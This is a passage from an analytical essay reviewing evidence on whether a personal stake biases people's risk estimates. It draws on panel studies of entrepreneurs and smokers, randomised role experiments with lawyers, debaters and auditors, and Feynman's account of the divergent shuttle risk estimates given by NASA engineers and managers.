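People who start businesses may also have good reasons for optimism that a survey misses. Bengtsson and Ekeblom (2014), in *The Bright but Right View?*, point out that someone who finds a good business opportunity will rationally take it and expect to do well. They therefore used Swedish surveys that asked about the national economy, which no single respondent could noticeably affect. In 180,814 responses from 1996 to 2009, entrepreneurs were more optimistic than other people about the country's economy over the next year, and their forecasts were more accurate.

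A gap between two groups can therefore mean that the outsiders are too pessimistic. But the Swedish economy grew in most of those years, so people who always predicted growth would usually have been right. Bengtsson and Ekeblom accept that entrepreneurs would probably have been less accurate in a period of mostly falling output. Builders of a technology that has not yet had a disaster have the same advantage, because the lowest risk estimate will look the most accurate until one happens.

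The British self-employed were forecasting their own finances, which is very different from forecasting how the country will do. In the Swedish data, the correlation between people's expectations for the country and for themselves was only about 0.2. In Britain, even people who were never self-employed were slightly too optimistic, so unduly pessimistic employees can't explain the gap there.

Later earnings are a stricter test of whether the British optimists had spotted good opportunities, because if they had, they should have earned more than other business owners. In *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, de Meza, Dawson and colleagues (2019) used the same panel to measure people's optimism while they were employees, leaving out the last year before any switch. They then compared people's later earnings, allowing for how well they had done as employees. Among business owners, each additional standard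 deviation of optimism went with earnings £283 a month lower, about a fifth of the average. Owners with below-average optimism earned 32% more than those with above-average optimism.

Among people who remained employees, earnings were £48 a month higher for each standard deviation of optimism. Luck probably explains this. An employee who makes a sensible forecast and then has an unlucky year will look like an optimist, and will tend to earn more once their luck returns to normal. The same effect should have raised the earnings of business owners who looked optimistic, so optimism may have cost them more than £283.

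Optimists could earn less because they start businesses that a realist would turn down, or because they run them badly. The first explanation is a selection effect, as in Van den Steen's model, where people tend to choose the options they overrate. De Meza and colleagues support it by arguing that if misjudgements made people run their businesses badly, realists would do best and pessimists would lose money too. Instead, earnings fell steadily as optimism rose. But only 618 people in the study went on to own a business, so it could have missed a peak in earnings among realists.

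Optimism played a fairly small part in who started a business. Future owners were about an eighth of a standard deviation more optimistic than other employees. An increase of one standard deviation in optimism raised a person's chance of becoming an owner by 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 7.6%. The true relationship may be stronger, because a few rough forecasts per person measure optimism imprecisely. The measure does seem to pick up a general trait, since heavy smokers and married people who later divorced also scored higher on it.

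### Smokers who quit and start again

Smokers often quit and then start again, so a study that questions the same people repeatedly can show whether their beliefs change back when they relapse. In *Patterns of cognitive dissonance-reducing beliefs among smokers*, Fotuhi, Fong and colleagues (2013) questioned people in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia three times between 2002 and 2004. About 2,700 smoked throughout, 169 quit by the second interview and stayed off cigarettes, and 105 quit by the second interview but relapsed by the third.

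People rated their agreement with two kinds of rationalisation on a scale from 1 to 5. "Functional" beliefs concern the benefits of smoking, such as better concentration. "Risk-minimising" beliefs play down the harm, for example by holding that the medical evidence is exaggerated. Average agreement changed as follows:

| Group and type of belief | Between the first and second interviews | Between the second and third |
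|---|---|---|
| Stayed off cigarettes, functional | −0.62 | −0.17 |
| Relapsed, functional | −0.56 | +0.43 |
| Stayed off cigarettes, risk-minimising | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| Relapsed, risk-minimising | −0.18 | About +0.10 |

Cognitive dissonance theory predicts this pattern, because people no longer need to justify smoking once they quit, but need to again if they relapse. Learning is a poor explanation, because the medical evidence is very unlikely to have changed direction twice in two years.

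The large changes in functional beliefs are weaker evidence of rationalisation than they seem. One of the statements was that smoking is an important part of the person's life. That becomes less true when someone stops smoking and true again when they relapse, so their answer could change without any rationalisation.

The risk-minimising beliefs are closer to a risk estimate, and they fell by only about a fifth of a point when people quit. The rise after relapse was small enough that it could have been due to chance. But Fotuhi and colleagues found a clearer rise when they repeated the analysis with the second, third and fourth rounds of the survey. Smokers who relapsed averaged 2.50 before quitting, 2.34 while off cigarettes and 2.56 after starting again.

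The quitters had been off cigarettes for at least 30 days by the second interview, so it is unclear whether they became more worried after quitting or quit because they had become more worried. Fotuhi and colleagues tried to settle this by testing whether quitters' beliefs at the second interview predicted who would relapse. The beliefs did not predict relapse, which the researchers took as a sign that behaviour changes first and beliefs follow. But with only 274 quitters, the test could have missed a moderate effect, and it dealt with why people relapse rather than why they quit.

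At the start, when everyone still smoked, those who would go on smoking throughout already agreed more with both kinds of rationalisation than those who would quit. A survey that compared smokers with ex-smokers only at the end could not have separated this earlier difference from the change that came with quitting.

An Indian panel seems to give a different result for beliefs about risk. Sidhu, Pednekar and colleagues (2022) followed 1,112 smokers between 2010 and 2013, of whom 78 quit, in *Smoking-related psychosocial beliefs and justifications among smokers in India*. Functional beliefs weakened among the quitters, but risk-minimising beliefs did not change significantly overall.

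The Indian survey is only weak evidence against the four-country study. It included three risk-minimising statements, but quitters were not asked about one of them (that everybody has to die of something, so why not enjoy smoking). Quitters did become significantly less likely to agree with the second, that smoking is no more risky than many other things people do. The third was that the medical evidence is exaggerated, and smokers' average agreement with it was 1.9 out of 5 at the start, so it had little room to fall.

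Fotuhi and colleagues suggest that beliefs about risk changed less than beliefs about benefits because public knowledge of the harm limits what smokers can tell themselves. The claim that smoking is relaxing is harder to dispute than the claim that it is safe. If this is right, people who work on a new technology with no accident record may be freer than smokers to change their risk estimates.

### Climbers over a single visit

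Climbers' estimates changed much faster. Raue, Kolodziej and colleagues (2018), in *Risks Seem Low While Climbing High*, asked 57 people at a German climbing gym to rate the chance of falling and of eight other risks, such as injury or equipment failure. The scale ran from 0 (very unlikely) to 100 (very likely).

| | Night before | On arrival | After the first route | Before the last route | Outside, afterwards |
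|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 31.0 | 27.7 | 15.5 | 25.3 | 28.4 |
| Average of the other risks | 8.9 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Climbers' rating of the risk of falling halved once they had started climbing and had almost recovered by the time they left. Raue and colleagues think physical activity improves people's mood, which makes danger seem smaller. But a temporary effect of being active doesn't explain very well why most of the recovery came before the climbers started their last route, or why the index of other risks never really recovered.

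One problem is that the question's meaning shifts during the day, because it asked how likely each event was "on that same day". Suppose a climber plans ten routes and has a 3.6% chance of falling on each. On arrival, the chance of at least one fall is about 31%. If they have not fallen, it drops to 3.6% before the last route and to zero once they leave the gym. An unbiased climber who took the question literally would therefore lower their answer throughout a visit without a fall. The final average of 28.4 may mean that some people had fallen, or that many were rating the risk of a typical visit.

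The climbers could also have been learning. Raue and colleagues acknowledge that getting up a route without falling may have reassured people, regardless of how the exercise affected their mood. The study had no control group, such as people who spent the same time at the gym without climbing, so we can't tell how much the ratings would have changed simply because people were answering the same questions for the fifth time.

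Observers also counted mistakes by the climbers and the partners who held their ropes. The average rose from 4.5 on the first route to 5.6 on the second, around the time when people thought a fall was least likely. Nearly all the mistakes were minor. More experienced climbers rated a fall as less likely but made more mistakes, perhaps because they were complacent or because they knew which rules they could safely relax.

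Even with these doubts, the study matters for panel design, because one person's rating of a risk can apparently halve within a day. If researchers question recruits at home before they start the job and at their desks a year later, they may mistake the effect of the setting for a change in what the recruits believe.

### When the worried leave

A group's average risk estimate can fall without anyone changing their mind if the more worried people leave. Suppose half of a company's 100 recruits put the chance of a disaster at 2% and half put it at 12%. If half of the worried recruits then leave, the average falls from 7% to 5.3%. A study that follows the same people can correct for this by comparing the 75 who stayed with their own first answers, which also averaged 5.3%.

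But looking only at people who stay can also create an effect that isn't there. Suppose instead that all 100 recruits start at 7%. The first year of work reassures half of them, who drop to 2%, and alarms the other half, who rise to 12%. The average is still 7%, so the work has had no effect on average. If half of the alarmed group then leaves, the remaining 75 average 5.3%. All 75 said 7% when they joined, so even comparing each person's estimates before and after will wrongly suggest that the job lowers estimates on average.

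| | Stayers, on joining | Stayers, now | All recruits, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's views changed | 5.3% | 5.3% | 7% |
| Work reassured half and alarmed half | 7% | 5.3% | 7% |

To get the right answer in the second case, researchers would have to keep questioning people after they leave. This is difficult because people who leave a job may move away, lose interest or have signed agreements not to discuss it.

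Panels also lose people for reasons that have nothing to do with work. The British survey lost 12% of its original members after the first round, 7% after the second, and then an average of 2.4% each year. On those figures, more than half had left by the 18th round. Dawson and colleagues assumed that the losses were random, but they may not have been. A forecast can only count as wrong if the person takes part again the following year, so someone who expected a good year, went bankrupt and then refused the next interview would add nothing to the measured optimism of the self-employed.

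### Learning or motive

The main weakness of panel studies is that they cannot easily show whether people's risk estimates change because of what they learn or because of motivated reasoning, since a new job gives people inside information and a stake in the technology at the same time.

More frequent interviews would help a little. If someone's estimate fell between accepting a job and starting it, that would point to motivated reasoning, since the person would have seen little of the evidence available to insiders. The British employees in their last year before self-employment (the entering group) were in roughly this position. Their adjusted lead over the never group was 5.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the future group and 11.2 for the current group. But the difference between the entering and future groups could be due to chance. The entering group was also forecasting its first year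 in business, so the subject of the forecast had already changed.

Knowing the outcomes helps much more. The currently self-employed were more hopeful about their finances than people who were never self-employed, yet their finances turned out no better on average, so greater knowledge of their own prospects is unlikely to explain the difference. Nobody can compare expectations with outcomes in this way for a disaster that has never occurred.

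Following people after they leave is also less conclusive for builders than for smokers. The evidence about smoking is public, so a smoker who quits can still see all of it. An engineer who leaves a nuclear company no longer has a stake in its reactors, but also stops seeing the latest test results. If the engineer's estimate of the risk rises over the next two years, the wish to believe the reactors are safe may have faded, or the engineer may have missed some reassuring results.

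People also choose when to leave. An engineer might grow steadily more worried over a year and then resign. Yearly interviews would record a low risk estimate just before the resignation and a high one at the next interview, as if leaving had caused the change. The smoking studies have the same problem with quitting, and the British study has it with self-employment. In all of them, the people whose stake changed had chosen that change, possibly because they had already begun to see the risk differently.

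## Studies in which chance decides who has a stake

Researchers can rule out self-selection by assigning stakes at random. They give a random half of a group a reason to hope for one answer and the other half a reason to hope for the opposite. Any difference between the halves beyond chance is then an effect of the stake, as in the job lottery imagined earlier.

Lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean towards their own side. Assigning sides by chance matters here because lawyers have some choice about which side to work for, as Spamann (2020) notes in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, and some may have joined the side they already expected to win. Spamann also explains how an experiment can detect bias when nobody knows the right answer. A case has only one true chance of success, so if people on opposite sides have read the same papers and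 their predictions differ on average, at least one side must be wrong.

Most of these experiments also give both sides the same information, so inside knowledge can't explain the gap as it might in a panel study.

### A motorcycle accident

For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and each lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes they took. If they failed to agree, they were bound by the ruling of a judge who had read the same file. The judge had awarded $30,560, but the participants didn't know that.

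Before bargaining, each person guessed the judge's award. According to lecture slides by the economist David Autor, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), participants earned $1 for a guess within $5,000 of the true figure and $1 for every $10,000 gained in the settlement. The stakes were tiny, and a biased guess could only lose them money.

In an earlier experiment with 160 people, who were not paid for accurate guesses, those playing the plaintiff expected the judge to award $14,527 more than those playing the defendant did. The 1995 version, with 94 people, varied when participants learned their roles. Some learned them before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and guessed the award, just before the bargaining began. The gap between the two sides' guesses was about $25,500 larger among pairs who knew their roles from the start.

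Participants who learned their roles after reading the file also settled more often and sooner, according to Caballero and López-Pérez's (2020) review of the evidence, *Economic Models of Optimism*. They disagreed less about which arguments were important, even though they rated the arguments after the bargaining, when everyone had spent up to half an hour on one side. Reading the file without a stake therefore seems to have protected them from bias for at least that long. Autor's slides suggest that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) likewise conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

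If builders behave similarly, someone who studied a reactor's accident analyses at university before joining the company would be less biased about them than a colleague who first read them as an employee. But builders see most of the evidence after they join.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results, but with a smaller effect. Knowing one's role first widened the gap in guesses by 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original.

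The bias was also fairly easy to remove. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff used the same case with 98 business students, who earned money or points towards their grade for accurate guesses. In the ordinary version, plaintiffs expected $21,783 more than defendants, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. When students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was $4,676, small enough to be due to chance, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

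### Students and debaters who argue a side

In Spamann's own experiment, 391 students in law classes at two American universities worked in groups of three to act out a Supreme Court hearing about insider trading. One student argued for the government, one argued for the accused trader, and one sat as judge. Draws from a hat, random numbers or the alphabetical order of surnames decided the roles. In five of the six semesters, students learned their role and read a short summary of the case in class, argued it for ten minutes, and then predicted the winner in an anonymous survey. Students received no payment for accurate predictions.

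Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the judges and a fifth of the students who had argued against it. In two semesters, a randomly chosen half of the class read a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", but it had no clear effect.

Competitive debaters are well practiced at arguing sides they did not choose. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Chance decided which side of each motion the debaters argued, and they had 15 minutes to prepare. They answered the survey just before they began to speak.

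One debate motion was that the European Union's introduction of free movement was regrettable. Debaters estimated the chance that a related factual claim was true. For this motion, the claim was that over 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in Europe's passport-free area. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the results. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

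Across 19 motions, debaters supporting a motion thought that claims helpful to it were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than its opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that its supporters would win elsewhere. Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation. But how debaters divided money between charities before the debate barely depended on their side.

An hour of hearing the other side's arguments did not clearly bring the two sides closer together. After the debate, the gap was 5.1 points in factual beliefs and 7.9 in confidence, and neither had changed by clearly more than chance. Debaters could name more arguments for the other side than before, so they had listened. At two competitions, the researchers asked about facts again the next day, after the debaters had taken part in at least one other debate, and about 80% of the gap in factual beliefs remained.

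Debaters with more than the median years of experience were less biased about facts, with a gap of about 4 points compared with 10 points among the rest. But experience made no difference to how confident debaters were in their side. An experienced builder might therefore judge test results fairly accurately and still overrate the overall case for the technology.

Schwardmann and colleagues offered a prize of either 5 or 50 euros to test whether money would make people more accurate. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the smaller prize and 8.1 with the larger, while the gap in confidence was 9.0 points with the smaller prize and 5.0 with the larger. Either difference could be due to chance. In the simple illustration of Brunnermeier and Parker's theory given earlier, making mistakes ten times as costly would cut the best bias to a tenth of its size, so the factual gap should have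 fallen below 1 point, which it clearly did not. But even with the 50-euro prize, biased answers cost debaters only about 2 euros on average, a loss they may not have noticed.

### Auditors and advisers

Professional auditors are closer to builders because they judge technical material for a living and their clients usually want a particular answer. For *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman asked 139 auditors at one of America's four largest accounting firms to judge five difficult cases. Nine later withdrew their answers. Half of the auditors were asked to imagine that the company under review had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in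 the same direction, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Nobody paid the auditors for accuracy, and they only had to imagine a client. They also had reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a criminal conviction. A real client who pays every year might influence them more.

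Two further experiments used members of the public. In each, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a company, each with an adviser. After advising their clients, the advisers gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. To encourage honesty, the experimenter paid them an extra $3 if their valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of professors had settled on. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. In the second, the figures were $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

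The advisers did not have quite the same information, because they had seen their own client's valuation first, and sellers named higher prices than buyers. But the sellers' advisers still gave higher valuations when Moore and colleagues allowed for this in the first experiment. The advisers knew that their role had affected them but underestimated how much. In that experiment, the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

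The form of payment seemed to matter less than the relationship with the client. Some advisers received a flat fee, some received a share of their client's gains, and some could earn a bonus from the client. The bias in their private valuations did not differ clearly among these groups. But each combination of side and payment had only about nine advisers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of payment.

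### How large the effects are

The table shows the gaps between people with different stakes on a common scale. The gaps for the law students, auditors and advisers are calculated from the averages and spreads in the original papers.

| Experiment | Participants | Gap in standard deviations | Paid for accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident case, 1993 | 160 | 0.8 | No |
| Accident case, 1995 | 94 | 0.9 (0.4 in the replication) | Yes |
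| Law students (Spamann) | 391 | 0.7 | No |
| Auditors (Moore and colleagues) | 130 | 0.4 | No |
| Advisers, first experiment | 56 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Advisers, second experiment | 56 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Debaters, facts (Schwardmann and colleagues) | 473 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Debaters, confidence | 473 | 0.2 | Yes |

Some of the largest gaps come from experiments that paid for accuracy, so payment doesn't explain the differences. The effects were smaller among practised people, the auditors and debaters, than among newcomers. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that their average effect, including the charity choices, was 21% of the average in earlier laboratory studies. They suggest that the earlier effects were larger because journals prefer striking results and laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are easily swayed. The effect also varied by topic. On a motion about hiring private military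 companies to fight terrorism, the bias in factual beliefs was more than three times the average.

Most of these gaps are between people on opposing sides. Builders' estimates are usually compared with those of people who have no side, and if both sides are equally biased, that gap should be roughly half as large. The debates provide some support for this. At the online competitions, the average factual belief was 60.5% among a motion's supporters, 51.5% among its opponents and 54.6% among the adjudicators, who had no side.

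### Wanting to win or looking from one side

In these experiments the role caused the belief, but that doesn't mean people believed what they wanted to be true. Someone who spends 15 minutes collecting arguments for a motion will have more of them in mind afterwards, and may forget to allow for having searched for them, even if they don't care who wins.

Several results point towards this explanation. Just before speaking at the online competitions, debaters could think of more arguments for their own side than for the other (57% of those they named), and Schwardmann and colleagues found that this imbalance accounted for part of the bias. The business students who listed the weaknesses in their case wanted to win as much as the others did, yet their bias largely disappeared. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias continues after the role ends,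 when people no longer have a reason to distort their view.

There is also some evidence that people have a motive to believe the case they argue. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side received higher scores, so believing one's own case may help someone persuade others. The influential theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better would explain this. Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, set out to test whether self-persuasion really is self-deception. Whichever explanation is right, telling people to be objective isn't enough to prevent the bias. In an experiment described in *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014), people investigated a cheating case for either the university or the student. Although they had been told to be fair, their judgements still leaned towards the side they were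 working for.

The distinction matters for builders because an engineer who spends years finding ways to make a system safe may come to underestimate its dangers without wanting to. In that case, reducing the engineer's shareholding would not help much, but requiring the engineer to write down how the system could fail might.

### Squatters who received land titles

In a natural experiment in Argentina, people held a much larger stake for years. In 1981, landless families occupied an area on the edge of Buenos Aires that turned out to have private owners. The government later offered to compensate the owners so that it could give the squatters legal title. Some owners accepted, while others fought the offer in court. Whether a family received title therefore depended on who happened to own its plot, which the squatters could not have known when they arrived.

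Rafael Di Tella, Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky compared the two groups in *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007). Families with land titles were more likely than those without to say that money is important for happiness and that people can succeed on their own. They scored about 20% higher on an index of such pro-market beliefs, although the two groups otherwise led similar lives. The researchers did not pay people for accurate answers, and most of these questions have no correct answer.

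Schwardmann and colleagues call this result suggestive of motivated reasoning. People who own property have a reason to think well of a system that protects it. But owners may also learn from experience that individual effort pays, because they can invest in their houses without fear of eviction. Chance decided who became an owner, so self-selection cannot explain the result, but learning still could. A lottery for jobs at a nuclear plant would have the same problem, because the winners would get both a salary and first-hand experience of how the plant runs.

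### Where the effect fails to appear

Cognitive dissonance theory rests partly on a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than a comparison group did, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. Each comparison involved only 40 people. The theory's explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, so those students didn't need to believe what they said. By the same logic, a well-paid engineer should have less need to believe the plant is safe, because the salary already explains why they go to work.

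In 2024, David Vaidis and a large team published a much bigger test of the theory, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay in favour of something they opposed, after the researchers stressed that they were free to refuse. Others wrote the same kind of essay with little choice, and a third group wrote about a neutral topic. The theory predicts that people who freely chose to argue against their own view will change their minds the most, because they have the most to explain to themselves.

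The team found no significant difference between people who had a choice and those who did not, but people who had argued for the position became more favourable to it than those who had written about something neutral. Arguing a side changes minds, as it did among the debaters, but the need to justify a free choice may not be the reason. This weakens the case that builders estimate risks low because they are uncomfortable about having chosen dangerous work. Smokers' beliefs still changed when they quit and relapsed, but dissonance is now a less secure explanation.

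Experiments on wishful thinking address the simpler question of whether people think an event more likely because they would profit from it. Caballero and López-Pérez describe one by Guy Mayraz in which people predicted wheat prices from a chart. Some played farmers, who earned more if the price rose, and others played bakers, who earned more if it fell. All could also earn a bonus for accuracy. The farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers, which is consistent with wishful thinking.

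Other experiments found no such effect. Heger and Papageorge (2018) showed people urns with known proportions of white and black balls and paid them for accurately stating the chance of drawing white. Offering an extra payment if the ball was white did not raise their estimates. They did overestimate the chance of a white ball when it depended on whether they had answered an intelligence-test question correctly. Gotthard-Real (2017) promised people $7 if a particular state of affairs turned out to be true, showed them four unreliable clues, and paid them for accurately estimating the chance after each one. They did not overestimate it.

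In the urn experiment, people who knew the exact proportion of white balls had little room for wishful thinking. People have much more room for it when they estimate wheat prices or their own intelligence. This difference fits the earlier suggestion that people can be more biased about a technology with no accident record. It might also mean that pride in one's work biases estimates more than owning shares does. But Gotthard-Real's clues were uncertain too, so ambiguity alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause wishful thinking.

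The evidence that people give more weight to good news than to bad is also mixed. In their review, Caballero and López-Pérez list ten economic experiments on this question. Three found that people gave more weight to good news, three found that they gave more weight to bad news, and four found no difference. They conclude that preferences do shape beliefs, but that the more specific predictions of the economic models have mixed support at best.

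At least one prominent finding about convenient beliefs has also failed to replicate. In a 2015 experiment, people divided tokens with a partner who could secretly reduce the tokens' value in return for a side payment. Those who could keep more tokens were more likely to believe that the partner had cheated, which gave them an excuse for being selfish. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a similar experiment with more people and did not find this effect. If anything, those who could keep more tokens were less likely to believe that the partner had cheated.

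### Chemical workers who believed the warning

W. Kip Viscusi and Charles O'Connor varied the information given to people who already did hazardous work, whereas the experiments above varied people's stakes. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984) builds on earlier evidence that people accept jobs whose risks they don't fully understand, learn about those risks from experience, and quit if the danger proves too great for the wage.

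Viscusi and O'Connor asked more than 300 workers at American chemical plants to rate the risk of their jobs. They then showed each worker a hazard label for one of four substances and asked how risky the job would be if that substance replaced the chemicals the worker was using. Workers who saw the label for baking soda lowered their estimates. Those who saw labels for asbestos, TNT or an ingredient of tear gas raised theirs and wanted more pay to stay.

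These workers accepted both the warning and the good news, much as an unbiased learner would. If they had simply denied the danger, as people in dangerous jobs do in Akerlof and Dickens's model, they should have resisted the warning.

However, the labels described a hypothetical change, so no worker had spent years handling TNT and needed to feel at ease about it. The workers also had a reason to exaggerate the danger, because calling the job dangerous supports a demand for higher pay. Labels are also unusually clear evidence. An engineer can explain away an ambiguous test report more easily than a worker can explain away the word "asbestos". The experiment therefore counts against the idea that people in dangerous work ignore all warnings, but not against a smaller bias in how they read uncertain evidence.

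### From an afternoon's role to a career

A role that lasts an hour might be a poor guide to a job that lasts twenty years. If bias grew steadily with time, these experiments would greatly understate it, but there is no sign of this over the first few weeks. In one of Spamann's semesters, students learned their role five days before the hearing, and the gap between the two sides was 29 percentage points, close to the overall gap of 30. That group had only 51 advocates, so the comparison could have missed a large difference. An earlier study of law students who had typically spent over 30 hours on a case found a bias of similar size.

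Careers also add influences that the experiments leave out. Builders can choose which reports to read, and they spend their days with colleagues who have the same stake. In Bénabou's model of groups, a bias can appear in a company even if its members would show none on their own. On the other hand, an engineer who is often wrong about small faults will find out, which might keep their estimates accurate, although such feedback is rare for disasters.

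Most participants also had to argue for their side. Some builders do this too, when they present a safety case to a regulator or raise money from investors, but many write code or inspect welds and never have to persuade anyone. If arguing is what changes people's minds, these builders may be less affected than their managers, even if they own as many shares.

The size of the effect is also hard to translate into a risk estimate. Debaters judged claims about as likely to be true as false, whereas the risk of a disaster may be a few per cent. A 7-point gap centred on 50% puts each side 3.5 points from the middle, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.15. If a builder's stake reduced the odds of disaster by the same factor, as in Caplin and Leahy's rule, an estimate of 10% would become 8.8%. A bias of that size could not explain most of the gap between groups that estimate the risk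 at 4% and 9%. A builder's stake could well have a larger effect than a debater's, but none of these experiments measured it.

An experiment that assigns stakes at random can show that a stake is able to change beliefs, but even with a realistic stake, it can't show how much of the existing gap between builders' and other people's risk estimates comes from the work. Random assignment removes the selection effect among participants, so their answers can't be used to estimate its size outside the experiment. To estimate the work's share of the gap, a researcher would have to assume that builders react to their stake as the participants did.

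That assumption can be badly wrong. In an earlier example, a job lowered realists' estimates from 10% to 9% and optimists' from 7% to 4%. Suppose that one person in ten is an optimist and that only optimists become builders. An experiment that gave the job to a random sample of people would find an average fall of 1.2 points. The job would then seem to explain a fifth of the 6-point gap between builders and realists outside the field, when it actually explains half. The error could also run the other way. People who already thought the technology safe may have had little room to lower their estimates, in which case the job would lower a builder's estimate less than that of a participant who would not have chosen it.

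## Comparing people in different roles who judge the same system

The experiments could not measure the effect of a real career, but organisations allow a comparison between people who judge the same machine in different roles. An engineer, a manager who has to meet a launch date and an outside inspector may all work from much the same test reports. If their estimates still differ, role explains more of the gap, and knowledge less, than in comparisons between experts and the public.

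People aren't assigned to these roles at random, though. A company may promote the engineers who worry least, and an anxious engineer may turn down a job that involves approving launches. Roles also affect what people know, because news of a fault can lose detail before it reaches senior managers. The comparison therefore reduces how much selection and differences in knowledge could explain, but it doesn't rule out either.

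### The space shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ran from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

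One source for the higher figures was Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 past solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 4%. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring the figure to just below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew. They wrote in 1985 that because the shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

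In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman also describes asking three engineers and their manager at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the shuttle's main engines, to write down the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. The engineers' answers were around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it and, when Feynman pressed him, said 1 in 100,000.

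The appendix gives four groups' estimates of the chance of engine failure. The last column shows the chance that all 135 flights the shuttle eventually made would avoid such a failure if each estimate were right.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of mission failure due to the engines | Chance of none in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |
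| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |

Engineers also disagreed with each other. Rocketdyne's engineers put the risk 33 times lower than Marshall's did, although both groups worked on the same engines. Rocketdyne had more to lose if the engines looked unsafe, but its staff may also have known them best. Feynman's estimate was closer to Marshall's. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that time. He guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds, which is 500 flights' worth for a single engine. That gave a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting the faults that engineers knew about but had not yet fixed.

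### What the record settled

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, or about one in 68. If the risk of losing the shuttle had been 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Around the end of the programme in 2011, NASA's analysts retrospectively estimated the risk of the earliest flights at roughly 1 in 10, so even the engineers may have been too optimistic about those flights.

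However, the record doesn't rule out the managers' figure for the engines. A leaking booster destroyed Challenger, and insulating foam from the fuel tank fatally damaged Columbia's wing. One main engine shut down early in 1985, but the shuttle still reached orbit. NASA improved the engines after 1986, so the later flights don't cleanly test the estimates Feynman collected. Even so, the consultant's 2 in 100 now looks too high.

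Experience could have justified a little more confidence among the managers, but nowhere near their figure of 1 in 100,000. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That record had a 79% chance of occurring if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and was almost certain if the risk was 1 in 100,000. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely should have ended up with an estimate of about 1 in 230.

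Wishful thinking of the size seen in experiments can't explain a thousandfold gap either. The debaters' bias changed the odds by a factor of about 1.15, and getting from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 would require applying that factor about 50 times. The managers' wishes may have been far stronger than the debaters', or their figure may never have been an estimate in the ordinary sense. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* reported Feynman's charge that the agency had either misled Congress and the public on purpose or lacked common sense. If it misled them on purpose, managers may have privately agreed with the engineers. Feynman also did his interviews after the accident, which may have made the engineers more pessimistic.

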